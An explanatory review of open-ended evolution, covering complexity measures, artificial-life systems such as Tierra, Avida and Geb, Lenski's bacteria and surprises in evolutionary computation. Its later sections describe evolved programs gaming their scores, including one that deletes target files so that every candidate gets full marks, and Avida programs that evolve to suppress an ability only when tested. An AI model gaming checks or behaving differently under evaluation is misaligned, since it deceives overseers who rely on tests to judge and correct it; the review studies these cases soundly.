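| a million ones | low | low | low |
| a million fair coin tosses | high | low | low |
| perfect moves for a million chess positions, listed in a simple order | low | probably very high | low |

The chess moves are deep only if no equally short program can find them quickly, and nobody has proved this. Depth also misses some of what people mean by complexity. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) object in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that short, fast programs can produce very intricate patterns, which therefore have little depth.

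They also show that a short program with random inputs almost certainly produces an output of low sophistication, because the set in the first part of the description can consist of all the outputs that are about equally likely, and the program is enough to describe that set. An evolutionary algorithm with random mutations is such a program. A universe with simple laws, a simple beginning and random events is one too, so an eagle would also have low sophistication. Aaronson and colleagues consider the measure irrelevant to physical systems for this reason. If low sophistication showed that artificial evolution can't produce much, it would show the same about life on Earth.

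### When adaptation is undecidable

Some strings have nearly the highest possible sophistication. According to *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013), these strings encode answers to the halting problem for smaller programs, and no program can solve that problem in general. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues find a similar connection between uncomputability and strong open-ended evolution.

The theorem concerns an organism that changes according to a computable rule in an environment that may also change. The organism is adapted at a given time if a program of at most ε bits can compute the environment from the organism's state. Let δ1, δ2, δ3 and so on be the times at which it is adapted. Under the theorem, if the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no program can compute δi from i. This holds for two variants of the measures above, coarse sophistication and busy beaver logical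 depth, and for sophistication itself with a suitable margin of error.

To see why, suppose a program could compute every adaptation time. It could then produce the i-th adapted state from the number i. The program provides the structure of every state, and only i varies. When i has no short description, the program and i together are close to the shortest description of the state. The sophistication of that state is then hardly greater than the length of the program, however large i is. There are infinitely many such i, so sophistication keeps falling back to a low level, which strong open-ended evolution doesn't allow.

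As in Palessandro's model with the second selector, each step remains computable, but no program can list the moments that matter. Undecidability is necessary for open-endedness but does not guarantee it.

The theorem's proof also applies to a program's complete history, because a program can compute the state at step t from t. The complete history therefore never shows strong open-ended evolution, and only a selection of moments from it might. If the environment is computable too, a program can find adapted states by running every program of up to ε bits on each state until one of them outputs the environment. This would list infinitely many adaptation times, which a corollary of the theorem rules out. So if every adapted state counts, an ordinary program in a computable environment can't show strong open-ended evolution.

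If a computer could in principle simulate physics exactly, the same reasoning would apply to life on Earth, so it wouldn't count against artificial evolution in particular. The definition also measures complexity for an observer with unlimited time, who can treat everything a program does as a consequence of its code. It doesn't imply that the program's abilities ever decline.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

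For an example that does qualify, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues turn to metabiology, a mathematical theory of evolution by Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory. Chaitin writes in the journal Inference that the random evolution of DNA is too messy to discuss mathematically. He studies evolving programs instead:

1. An organism is a program that computes a whole number and stops. The larger the number, the fitter the organism.
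2. A mutation is also a program, which takes the organism as input and outputs a new one. Mutations are random, but shorter ones are more likely.
3. The new organism replaces the old one if it computes a larger number.

If programs are judged by the size of the numbers they compute, they can always improve, because there is no largest number. The benchmark is the busy beaver function BB(n), defined here as the largest number that a program of at most n bits can compute. BB(n) grows faster than any computable function, so no single method of making numbers bigger will keep up with it.

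Chaitin proved that evolution can reach a given level of complexity in far fewer steps than exhaustive search. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) gives the expected number of mutations needed to reach n bits of complexity, which is on the order of n²(log n)². For n = 100, this is about 440,000, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms. An exhaustive search would have to consider about 10^30 programs.

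However, step 3 requires knowing whether the new organism will ever stop, which is the halting problem. Chaitin assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers this question correctly. His chapter *Life as Evolving Software* has a section called "Hidden use of oracles". Hernández-Orozco and colleagues acknowledge that their version also needs a solution to the halting problem.

Without the oracle, a computer could still run all the candidates side by side and record the largest number found so far. For any given program length, the record would eventually reach the best possible value. But no computable formula can give the time this would take, so the speed comes from the oracle. Advocates of intelligent design call such help "active information", and in this case the crucial answers do come from outside the program.

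Hernández-Orozco and colleagues compare the biosphere to a huge parallel computer that keeps approximating solutions. They argue that nobody can know whether an organism will keep adapting, only that it has failed to, just as nobody can know that a program will stop until it does. This is a reasonable analogy for unpredictability, but natural selection has no oracle to reveal what organisms would eventually achieve, and acts only on those that have survived so far. Chaitin's result therefore shows that random changes can accumulate quickly with uncomputable help, but not that a program or nature can do the same alone.

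Using programs as mutations may still be useful. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) describes a first attempt to test this idea on synthetic and biological examples. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* reports that in such experiments, adaptation was faster than with uniformly random changes at single positions.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

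Finzi and colleagues argue that the limited time of real observers changes what counts as information. They begin with AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so K of the finished network is low. Yet the network stores megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, and it plays better than any human. Someone with unlimited time could work all this out from the original program, but for everyone else the network contains new knowledge.

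Finzi and colleagues measure such knowledge with what they call epiplexity. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. For each program P, they add its length to the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help:

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)].

The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program with the smallest total. It measures the structure that an observer with time T can learn. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable. Random noise has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because it has no structure to learn. A repeating string like 010101 has little of either.

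One experiment used three of the 256 rules for elementary cellular automata. The researchers generated random rows of 64 cells and applied one of the rules 48 times. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first and estimated epiplexity from how the models' errors fell during training.

| Rule | Progress in training | Unpredictable content | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|
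| 15 | quickly reached the best possible predictions | little | little |
| 30 | none | as much as possible | almost none |
| 54 | slow but continuing | a medium amount | a lot |

Each rule fits into eight bits, and generating the data took the same amount of computation each time. So computation can create structure that wasn't apparent in the rule, but it doesn't always.

A second experiment shows how such structure relates to the perfect chess program. One model had to predict the result of rule 54 directly, while another could work through the intermediate rows. When computing power was scarce, the direct model did better, apparently by learning recurring patterns and their collisions as a substitute for computation. Above a certain threshold, the other model suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule step by step. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply,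 since the rule is much shorter than a catalogue of patterns.

Chess players likewise need knowledge because they can't search every game to the end. If evolution works similarly, it could build up abilities over a long run that let an organism respond quickly. The low K of the whole process wouldn't prevent this.

How far the process can go remains unclear. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow without limit as the data get larger. But the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth, far slower than they observe in some natural data. They also stress that learnable structure may be useless for a particular task. Their experiments used cellular automata, chess games, text, images and similar data, so the results don't show that an evolving population would keep producing such structure.

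### Limits that nature shares

Like Banzhaf and colleagues, Adams and colleagues question whether unbounded evolution is physically possible. Aaronson and colleagues studied how complexity changes in a closed system by simulating cream mixing into coffee. They blurred each picture to remove random detail and measured how far a computer could compress the result. Complexity was low when the cream lay on top and low again once everything had mixed. In between, it rose to a peak comparable to the width of the simulated cup if the particles interacted, but never became large if they didn't.

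The universe seems to follow the same pattern. It began in a smooth, simple state, and physicists predict that it will return to a simple state, the heat death, in about 10^100 years. Life on Earth isn't a closed system, but both life and computers depend on energy from outside. Memory is a much weaker limit. At 10^18 steps per second, a machine with 53 bytes of memory could in principle run until the heat death without repeating a state.

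## Has any artificial system kept producing new things?

Artificial worlds stop producing new things long before they come near the limits set by memory or description length. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, observed that most of them quickly reach a state in which nothing qualitatively new appears. He wrote that none had been so interesting that its researcher was unwilling to switch it off. Stanley and Lehman blame fixed objectives for this kind of stagnation, so the most informative cases are systems with intrinsic selection, because they have no written objective that could cause it.

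### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes the best-known of these systems. Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", and put a single copy of it into the memory. All it can do is copy itself:

1. It searches the memory for two patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and works out its length from their positions.
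2. It claims a free block of memory of that length.
3. It runs its copy procedure, which copies its instructions into the block one at a time.
4. It divides, which gives the copy a processor of its own.

The processors take turns. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mainly old ones and those that make many errors. About one bit flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the ancestor contains a mistake.

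In Tierra, a single flipped bit can produce a parasite. The ancestor's copy procedure begins with the pattern 1100, and the whole program ends with 1110. If a mutation turns the first pattern into the second, the program identifies the start of its copy procedure as its own end. It then calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lacks the copy procedure. The offspring can't reproduce alone, but programs can read and run each other's code without being able to overwrite it, so it uses the copy procedure of a complete neighbour.

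Other programs then evolved in response. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions got around their resistance. Hyper-parasites captured the processor of any parasite that used their copy procedure and made it copy them instead. In populations full of hyper-parasites, programs appeared that could reproduce only in groups, followed by cheats that exploited the groups. Ray had designed none of these programs. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the smallest program to evolve needed only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

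Ray called this open-ended evolution. He expected that evolving machine code could reach any level of complexity, because similar instruction sets can carry out any computation. Standish tested whether complexity grew, using his own measure, which ignores instructions whose content makes no difference. He followed a run of six billion instructions in which Tierra gave longer programs proportionally more processor time, so that their length didn't put them at a disadvantage. Programs grew to as many as 526 instructions, but their complexity did not increase. The ancestor scored about 70 instructions, while a program of 397 instructions that appeared after 3.3 billion steps scored about 34. Standish adds that the run was not especially long.

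In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley offers a reason for the levelling off. The first parasites added a new way of living to Tierra, but most later innovations drove the previous programs extinct, so the programs kept changing without becoming more diverse.

### Avida

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown started Avida in 1993, modeling it on Tierra. It also begins with a handwritten ancestor that copies itself, but each program has its own protected memory, which other programs normally can't read or run, so Tierra's kind of parasite can't arise. Unlike Tierra, Avida can also reward programs for carrying out certain logical operations on numbers by giving them faster processors, which let them copy themselves sooner.

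Without these rewards, a program's only relevant trait is how fast it reproduces, and there is little left to evolve once it copies itself efficiently. Standish reports that Avida, like Tierra, at first produced a rich diversity of organisms and then petered out. He attributes this to simple environments whose possibilities the organisms soon exhausted. When Adami and colleagues added a sequence of operations to perform, the organisms became more complex over time, and in one such experiment programs evolved an operation called EQU. But someone has to write the list of operations, and a population that has mastered them all can improve only by performing them faster.

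### Geb and the Bedau–Packard test

Parasites are easy to recognise, but later changes may be too subtle to notice. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard therefore developed a statistical test for unbounded evolution. Geb was the first artificial system to pass it, according to its designer, Alastair Channon. His paper *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes both the test and Geb.

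Geb's world is a grid of 20 by 20 squares with at most one agent in each. An agent can turn left or right, move forward, or mate with or kill the agent in front of it. A neural network determines which action it takes, using inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The agent's genotype, which can vary in length, contains rules for growing the network. Geb has no score, so an agent's success depends entirely on what it and its neighbours do.

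In every run, the first agents to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to mate and kill. They kept each other moving by using their neighbours' signals as input. Channon then found "rebels" that responded to the same signals by turning towards the circling agents and attacking them. Later agents behaved differently from both, but their networks were too complicated for him to explain how.

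The test doesn't require anyone to understand the behaviour. It works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a type of component to follow, such as the genes in use.
2. A component's activity is the number of time steps for which it has been in use. If it disappears, its activity drops to zero.
3. A second run, the shadow, copies the timing of every birth and death but picks the individuals at random. It shows how long components last without selection.
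4. The shadow provides a threshold above which a component has probably survived because it is useful. Components that have recently passed this threshold make up the new activity.
5. The researcher looks at the long-term trends in new activity and in total activity, which is the sum over all components.

| Class | New activity | Total activity |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptive evolution | falls to zero | not decisive |
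| Bounded evolution | continues | levels off |
| Unbounded evolution | continues | keeps growing |

Total activity is the number of components times their mean activity, so it can grow because there are more components or because they stay in use longer. When Bedau, Snyder and Packard applied the test in 1998, the fossil record passed because its diversity grew. They suspected that no existing artificial system would pass.

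Channon ran Geb for six million time steps, with more than 580 million births. New activity continued and total activity kept growing. The number of components stayed limited because the world holds at most 400 agents and each network has at most 20 nodes. Geb passed because useful components kept accumulating activity.

Channon himself found two weaknesses in this result. A shadow run drifts away from the real one, so the comparison becomes less meaningful over time. Also, if the number of components is limited, a single gene that never disappears is enough to make mean activity grow forever. He therefore reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps and examined the median as well as the mean. Geb passed this stricter test in 15 of 20 runs. Of the other five populations, three effectively died out and two stagnated when their only remaining species stopped reproducing.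 Channon blames the small population size for these failures.

Geb is the best case on record for unbounded evolution under this test. But the test extrapolates from a finite run, and Channon admits that new behaviours in Geb become practically impossible to identify. Geb's networks also can't grow beyond 20 nodes, so its result is weak evidence that evolution can produce ever greater intelligence.

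### Passing the test with toy models

Maley tried to pass the test with the simplest possible models. He counts a quantity as unbounded if its highest value so far grows at least in proportion to time. A quantity that grows like the logarithm of time therefore counts as bounded, even if it never stops growing. He also considers only the period before a system fills its available space, because he thinks life on Earth is still in that period.

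His first model lets random 32-bit strings spread across an empty 256-by-256 grid. Diversity grows, but without selection. The second model rewards strings for being unlike their neighbours, and its new activity appears to fall towards zero.

In the third and most important model, every square contains a fixed string of 32 bits, called a host. "Parasites", also strings of 32 bits, spread over the grid, and a parasite's fitness is the number of its bits that match its host's. In effect, each square is a version of OneMax with its own target string. Maley stopped the runs when half the grid was full. Diversity and mean activity had grown throughout, and new activity was positive, so he classified the model as unbounded. He also classified a fourth model, in which the hosts evolve as well, as unbounded.

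Maley wrote that nobody would be satisfied with the third model as an example of open-ended evolution. The designer supplies all its niches, and its results never surprise anyone.

Channon denies that the third or fourth model passed, because the third had less new activity than its shadow and the fourth had lower mean activity than its shadow. Maley acknowledges the third model's shortfall but expects its new activity to overtake its shadow's if the model keeps growing. Channon also mentions that Stout and Spector tried to pass a modified version of the test with unlifelike systems and failed. They found that simple fitness functions tend to produce either constant innovation or lasting components, but not both.

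So the test is harder to fool than Maley's models suggest. But his objection to what it measures still holds. The test records how long components survive, not what they do, so a gene for turning in circles slightly better counts as much as one for a new sense.

### Measuring novelty in other ways

Maley also noticed that the test can miss real adaptation. In an arms race, a useful mutation spreads quickly and then disappears when the opponent adapts, so it never accumulates much activity. He suggested counting new components that spread faster than chance would allow. He also wanted a measure of whether the most complex organisms keep getting more complex. Emily Dolson and colleagues took up this idea in their 2019 MODES toolbox, which measures change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity separately.

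A more recent approach uses foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data. ASAL, a system by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, uses one to search for interesting artificial worlds. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses an ASAL-inspired score that is high when a simulation looks different from all its earlier steps. In its experiments, a language model that can interpret images also proposed a new target after each round, and the search adjusted the simulation to match. The patterns jumped from one distinct form to another. According to the paper, this suits a search for novelty but may be a serious drawback for anyone who wants each stage to build on the last.

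Visual novelty may also be a poor guide to whether a system can evolve. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) compared the ASAL scores of all 262,144 rules in a family of cellular automata with their ability to support self-replicating patterns, and found almost no correlation (−0.002). Many rules that supported replication produced repetitive pictures, while other rules produced novel-looking pictures without supporting replication. A world with a high score may therefore lack self-replication, the first requirement for evolution.

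### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that copies itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random code to see whether self-copying programs would appear on their own.

Their main experiments use BFF, an extension of a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. A "soup" contains 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, so a typical program starts with two or three. The computer repeatedly joins two programs end to end, runs the result for a limited number of steps and separates them again. Since the code can overwrite itself, both programs may change. The computer does not score the programs, and no program enters or leaves the soup.

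If a program S happens to copy itself over a neighboring program F, the result is two copies of S. Stable replicators of this kind appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs with the same settings. They also appeared when the researchers switched off random mutations, which suggests that programs altering one another were enough. The researchers got similar results with other languages, including the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They saw no replicators in SUBLEQ, where even the shortest handwritten replicators are considerably longer than in the other languages.

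This length matters because chance alone can find a short replicator. *BFF* (2026), a follow-up that shares the language's name, credits Vassilis Papadopoulos with pointing out how quickly random search finds self-replicators. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that self-modification is the main cause of replicators in most of their set-ups. Under either explanation, the first replicator arose without anyone writing it.

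The result is less informative about what happens once replicators appear. The researchers detect replicators with a measure called high-order entropy, which is close to zero for random noise and rises when many programs share the same pattern, so a soup full of copies of a single program can score well. They do report that the dynamics become increasingly complex after the first replicators appear, and that different replicators compete for space in versions with a spatial layout.

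*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points to a possible limit. BFF's interpreter is fixed, so organisms can find new ways to use its ten instructions but can't add more. In Nils Barricelli's early experiments with self-reproducing numbers, by contrast, what the paper calls norms could define the rules of interaction.

### Bacteria in a flask

The fossil record covers billions of years, so it is hard to compare with a computer run. Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* is closer in scale. In 1988 he started twelve populations from the same strain. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations before the next transfer. The researchers also freeze samples so they can make the bacteria compete directly against their ancestors.

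Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski asked in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013) whether fitness was approaching a ceiling. They compared two curves for fitness w after t generations:

| Curve | Formula | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | w = 1 + ct/(d + t) | 1 + c |
| Power law | w = (1 + bt)^a | none |

The power law fitted better. When fitted to data from only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the measurements up to generation 50,000 more accurately. By then the bacteria were growing about 70% faster than their ancestor in direct competition.

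Even without a ceiling, progress becomes extremely slow. The exponent a is about 0.1, so doubling fitness again would take roughly a thousand times as many generations. Higher fitness also doesn't have to involve anything new, since a bacterium may just do the same things faster. One population did gain a new ability, but only after about 31,000 generations, so an experiment stopped at generation 30,000 would have missed it. The bacteria began to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks all along but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present.

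### Why artificial worlds level off

Taylor proposes five requirements that he considers necessary and jointly sufficient for open-ended evolution. Tierra and Avida meet some of them only in part:

| Requirement | Tierra and Avida |
|---|---|
| Individuals reproduce reliably | Yes, but through built-in memory protection, which limits how programs can affect each other |
| The medium allows practically unlimited kinds of individuals and interactions | Many programs are possible, but they can't evolve new senses or new ways to act |
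| Individuals can have more complex offspring | Yes, but a fixed processor interprets the code |
| Mutations often lead to other viable individuals | Ray designed Tierra's small instruction set to help with this |
| Something keeps driving change | Only weakly, since organisms do little to change each other's surroundings |

The list is a useful diagnosis, but it is hard to test whether the five requirements are enough. If a system met them all and still levelled off, a defender of the list could say that its medium wasn't rich enough or its drive wasn't strong enough.

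*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) says that most artificial evolutionary systems still show a burst of adaptation followed by stagnation. A common explanation for this stagnation is a lack of drive. The paper proposes a food chain in which some units live on the outputs of others, so the strategies that work keep changing. But Tierra's parasites and hosts also kept changing each other's circumstances, and its programs did not become more complex. Taylor notes that some kinds of drive produce change without greater complexity.

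The simplicity of artificial worlds probably matters more. Avida's organisms became more complex when they had more tasks to perform. However, Ray later connected a version of Tierra to the internet, and Standish reports that its complexity had not grown. A complicated environment doesn't help organisms that can't make use of it. The bacteria, by contrast, have kept improving for decades in a very simple flask. They started with thousands of genes and a rich chemistry, so much of what evolution had to work with was inside the organisms.

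Another possibility is that artificial organisms, unlike single cells, never combine into larger ones. Hiroki Sayama explored this in Hash Chemistry, a model in which groups of particles can reproduce as units. A hash function, a formula whose output looks random, assigns a fitness to a group of any size. The number of different replicating groups rose almost in a straight line, with no apparent limit, and the groups gradually became larger. New levels of organisation can therefore keep producing novelty, but the fitness values in this model are arbitrary, so a larger group isn't better at any task. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) continues the search for minimal models in which complexity grows.

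Artificial experiments are also small. By the end of a day, one of Lenski's flasks contains about 500 million bacteria. Geb's run of six million steps produced about as many births as one flask does in a little over a day. Standish's Tierra run had enough processor time for only about seven million copies of the ancestor. Some of these systems may have stopped before anything as rare as the evolution of citrate use could happen. But more computing power would not help a system like Maley's third model, in which a parasite that matches all 32 bits of its host has nothing left to improve.

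Critics could say that these explanations miss a more basic problem, that evolution levels off because it is programmed. Most of the record fits their prediction, and even Geb's success is debatable. But if programming itself caused the plateaus, changing the program shouldn't move them, and it does, as with Avida's tasks and POET's more varied courses. The critics' best reply is that a person made each change. Answering that objection would require a system that removes such limits by itself.

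### Can open-endedness itself evolve?

In *Evolved Open-Endedness, Not Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Howard Pattee and Sayama treat life's open-endedness as a product of evolution. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, they emphasise that organisms can create mechanisms, such as language, that make later evolution more open-ended. If so, a system could start with a narrow range of possibilities and widen it.

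Human culture may be an example of a process that keeps producing new things. Borg, Buskell and colleagues, in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, argue that it became unbounded in recent evolutionary history. Many animals learn from one another, and some build on what earlier generations did, but Borg and colleagues believe that only humans do so without limit. Genes produced brains that could learn socially. Tools, cooking and cooperation then changed which genes were useful, which made more learning possible. They also point out that accurate copying itself evolved, since the first replicating molecules had no mechanism for it.

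On this view, a designer must let evolution change how organisms inherit, interpret and exchange information, but doesn't have to provide open-endedness at the start. Tierra's programs can change how they copy themselves, but they can't change what an instruction means because the processor is fixed. They could perhaps build a new language on top of the old one, as people have built programming languages on fixed processors, although no Tierra program is known to have done so.

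If open-endedness can appear late, failure is also harder to recognise, because any plateau might come before another breakthrough and no finite run could rule that out. The idea is testable only if researchers say beforehand which mechanism should evolve and what it should make possible. In Tierra, for example, they could check whether programs evolve a shared code and, if so, whether more complex programs follow.

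## Do designed selection pressures produce capabilities nobody specified?

An artificial system may produce abilities its designer never specified, even if it eventually levels off. This matters for general intelligence because nobody can write a score for tasks nobody has thought of. If selection produces only the abilities that a score rewards, people will have to think of each one first.

Researchers who evolve programs and robots often report surprises, which come in three grades:

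| Grade | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen solution | a candidate does what the designer wanted, in a way the designer didn't expect | a circuit that tells two tones apart through effects engineers normally avoid |
| Exploit | a candidate scores well without doing what the designer wanted | a "sorting" program that always returns an empty list |
| Unrewarded ability | a candidate acquires a general skill that the score never mentions | an agent that learns to build things because building helps it hide |

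Programmed evolution can find a solution that its designer didn't foresee, but the designer still chose which ability to select for. Selecting for a narrow score could lead to general intelligence only if it also produced abilities that the score doesn't reward.

### Solutions that nobody foresaw

The best-documented unforeseen solutions come from the Avida experiment in which programs evolved the operation EQU. Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami published it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). EQU compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their bits agree. Avida's only logical instruction is NAND, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 everywhere else. A program can build EQU from five NANDs:

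1. n = NAND(a, b)
2. x = NAND(a, n)
3. y = NAND(b, n)
4. z = NAND(x, y), which is 1 wherever a and b differ
5. EQU = NAND(z, z), which reverses every bit of z

For example, if a is 1 and b is 0, the five results are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. The program must also fetch the numbers, store the intermediate results and output the final result.

The experimenters rewarded EQU and eight simpler operations, including the results of steps 1 and 4. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50.

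Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) add in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that the successful programs all differed, using between 17 and 43 instructions to perform EQU. Some of their ancestors became less fit before they improved. In two cases, a mutation halved the program's fitness but enabled a later mutation to complete the operation.

The failure without intermediate rewards supports Dembski's point that a search needs a suitable landscape. The experimenters knew that EQU was possible and chose operations that could serve as steps towards it. But they rewarded results without specifying how a program should produce them, and they could not have planned a route that went through harmful mutations.

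Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip that was far from anything an engineer would have designed. The chip's internal connections could be reconfigured, and he evolved them to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did this perfectly. According to Lehman and colleagues, it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on quirks of that particular chip. The circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled components that weren't connected to it, apparently because they had been influencing it through electromagnetic coupling.

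Thompson's search could use these physical side effects, which a simulation of pure logic would have left out, but the resulting circuit depended on one chip and one temperature. An unforeseen solution can therefore be less general than the conventional one.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell got a similar result when they tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), they report that some circuits instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. Such a circuit fails as an oscillator, because its signal stops when someone switches off the computers. But nobody had given the circuits an input for radio waves, so evolution had added a new sense, which Taylor considers impossible for the programs in Tierra and Avida.

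### Exploits of the score

The radio is partly an exploit, because Bird and Layzell rewarded a signal and got one from elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues think that this gap between what researchers mean to select and what they actually select is probably the most common source of surprise in the field. Their collection includes these cases:

| Aim | What the score measured | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
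| Repair a faulty sorting program | whether the output was in order | a program that always returned an empty list |
| Make a program produce the right output | how far the output differed from a stored target file | a program that deleted the target files, after which every candidate got full marks |
| Evolve creatures that jump | how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground | a tall pole with a heavy top that fell over and swung its foot into the air |
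| Play the video game Q*bert well | points | a sequence of moves that triggered a bug and raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million |

Exploits are evidence that a score does not contain its outcome in any useful sense, because the people who wrote these scores had something quite different in mind. But exploits also hinder the growth of intelligence, and a score that is easier to exploit will produce less skill. A program that gets full marks for an empty list is under no pressure to get better at sorting, and the Q*bert player could keep collecting points without learning to play the later levels.

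Sometimes exploits do require new abilities. To study how Avida's programs cope with high mutation rates, Charles Ofria needed to stop them from evolving faster replication. After every mutation, he paused the run, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then started to rise anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop replicating.

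Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Programs evolved that randomized whether they performed the tasks that speed up replication. If a program performs such a task with probability r, the chance that it skips the task during the test and performs it afterwards is r(1 − r). This is highest at r = 1/2, where the program passes the test and then benefits a quarter of the time. A program that always performs the task never passes. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

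Ofria's rule was meant to prevent an ability, but it instead favored programs that had the ability and did not show it when tested. The programs were not aware of the tests. Those that behaved differently under test survived because his procedure deleted the rest.

We don't know how often such outcomes occur. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose the best, so the collection can't show how many experiments went as planned. They also describe surprise as subjective and suggest surveying researchers about it. But a single case is enough to show that a program can produce such an outcome.

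### Marks's objection

In *Computers can develop creative solutions on their own!*, Marks responds to this collection by arguing that programmers may be surprised by which solution wins, but that it comes "from a range they built in". He describes his own simulation, in which predators called Bullies hunted prey called Dweebs, and evolution maximised how long the Dweeb swarm lasted. In the winning strategy, one Dweeb led the Bullies in circles while the others huddled in a corner. When the Bullies caught it, another Dweeb took its place. Marks was surprised, but he insists that this was one of the possible solutions he and his colleagues had programmed.

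The strategy was certainly in the search space. But every book is in the space of texts, and the people who invented the alphabet didn't write them all. To build a range of possibilities, a programmer only has to define the form of a candidate. Finding a good one is the hard part, and Marks didn't do that himself. (He also says that programmers bias the search towards good solutions, which is the contribution that he and Dembski measure as active information.)

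One of his examples weakens his argument. He mentions a simulated six-legged bug that walked on its elbows "when turned upside down", but in Lehman and colleagues' account, the robot turned itself over. The researchers had used MAP-Elites to find the fastest gait for each combination of foot-contact times, measured as the share of time that each of the six feet touched the ground. The range they programmed included 0% for every foot, but they expected that cell to stay empty because they thought a robot couldn't walk without using its feet. The robot that filled it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

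Marks would be impressed if the bug learned to jump a chasm as wide as its body is long "without any programming whatever". If he means that nobody programs the jump itself, POET's walkers come close, because some learned to jump although they were rewarded for moving forward. If he also rules out programming anything that leads to a jump, such as the ground, the legs or a reward for progress, no simulated creature can pass. Real animals wouldn't pass a comparable test either, because their bodies and surroundings also came from somewhere.

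His objection is more convincing as a claim about limits. A Dweeb can only move around, so no amount of evolution will give it a language or a weapon.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, studied what happens when a reward says nothing about the skills that help to earn it. They trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The reward had very few parts:

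- Each hider receives +1 at every step if all the hiders are out of sight, and −1 if a seeker can see any of them.
- Each seeker receives the opposite.
- An agent that strays too far from the 18-metre play area loses 10.
- Nobody receives anything during the first 96 of the 240 steps, while the seekers can't move and the hiders can prepare.

So the reward covered visibility and the boundary but not boxes, ramps, building or teamwork. The designers had, however, given the agents the ability to grab nearby objects and lock them in place. These strategies followed:

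| Strategy | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | at the start |
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them | after about 25 million games |
| Seekers move ramps to the shelters and climb in | about 75 million games later |
| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | about 10 million games later |
| Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter | after 380 million games in total |
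| Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter | in response to box riding |

Each strategy changed the problem for the other team, so progress continued although the reward stayed the same. The same thing happens in the tournament of chess programs, but those programs only play chess, while the hiders also learned to build and to divide the work. In teams of two or three, each hider often fetched its own box.

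Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. The seekers could ride a box only because the simulation let an agent push itself along even when its feet weren't on the ground. Whether this counts as a solution or an exploit depends on whether one thinks the seekers should obey the simulation's physics or the real world's.

To test whether the agents had learned anything general, the researchers trained them on each of five new tasks in the same world. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had first trained by exploring, with rewards for reaching situations they had rarely been in.

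| Task | How hide-and-seek agents compared |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went left or right behind a wall | slightly worse than the explorers |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as agents from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

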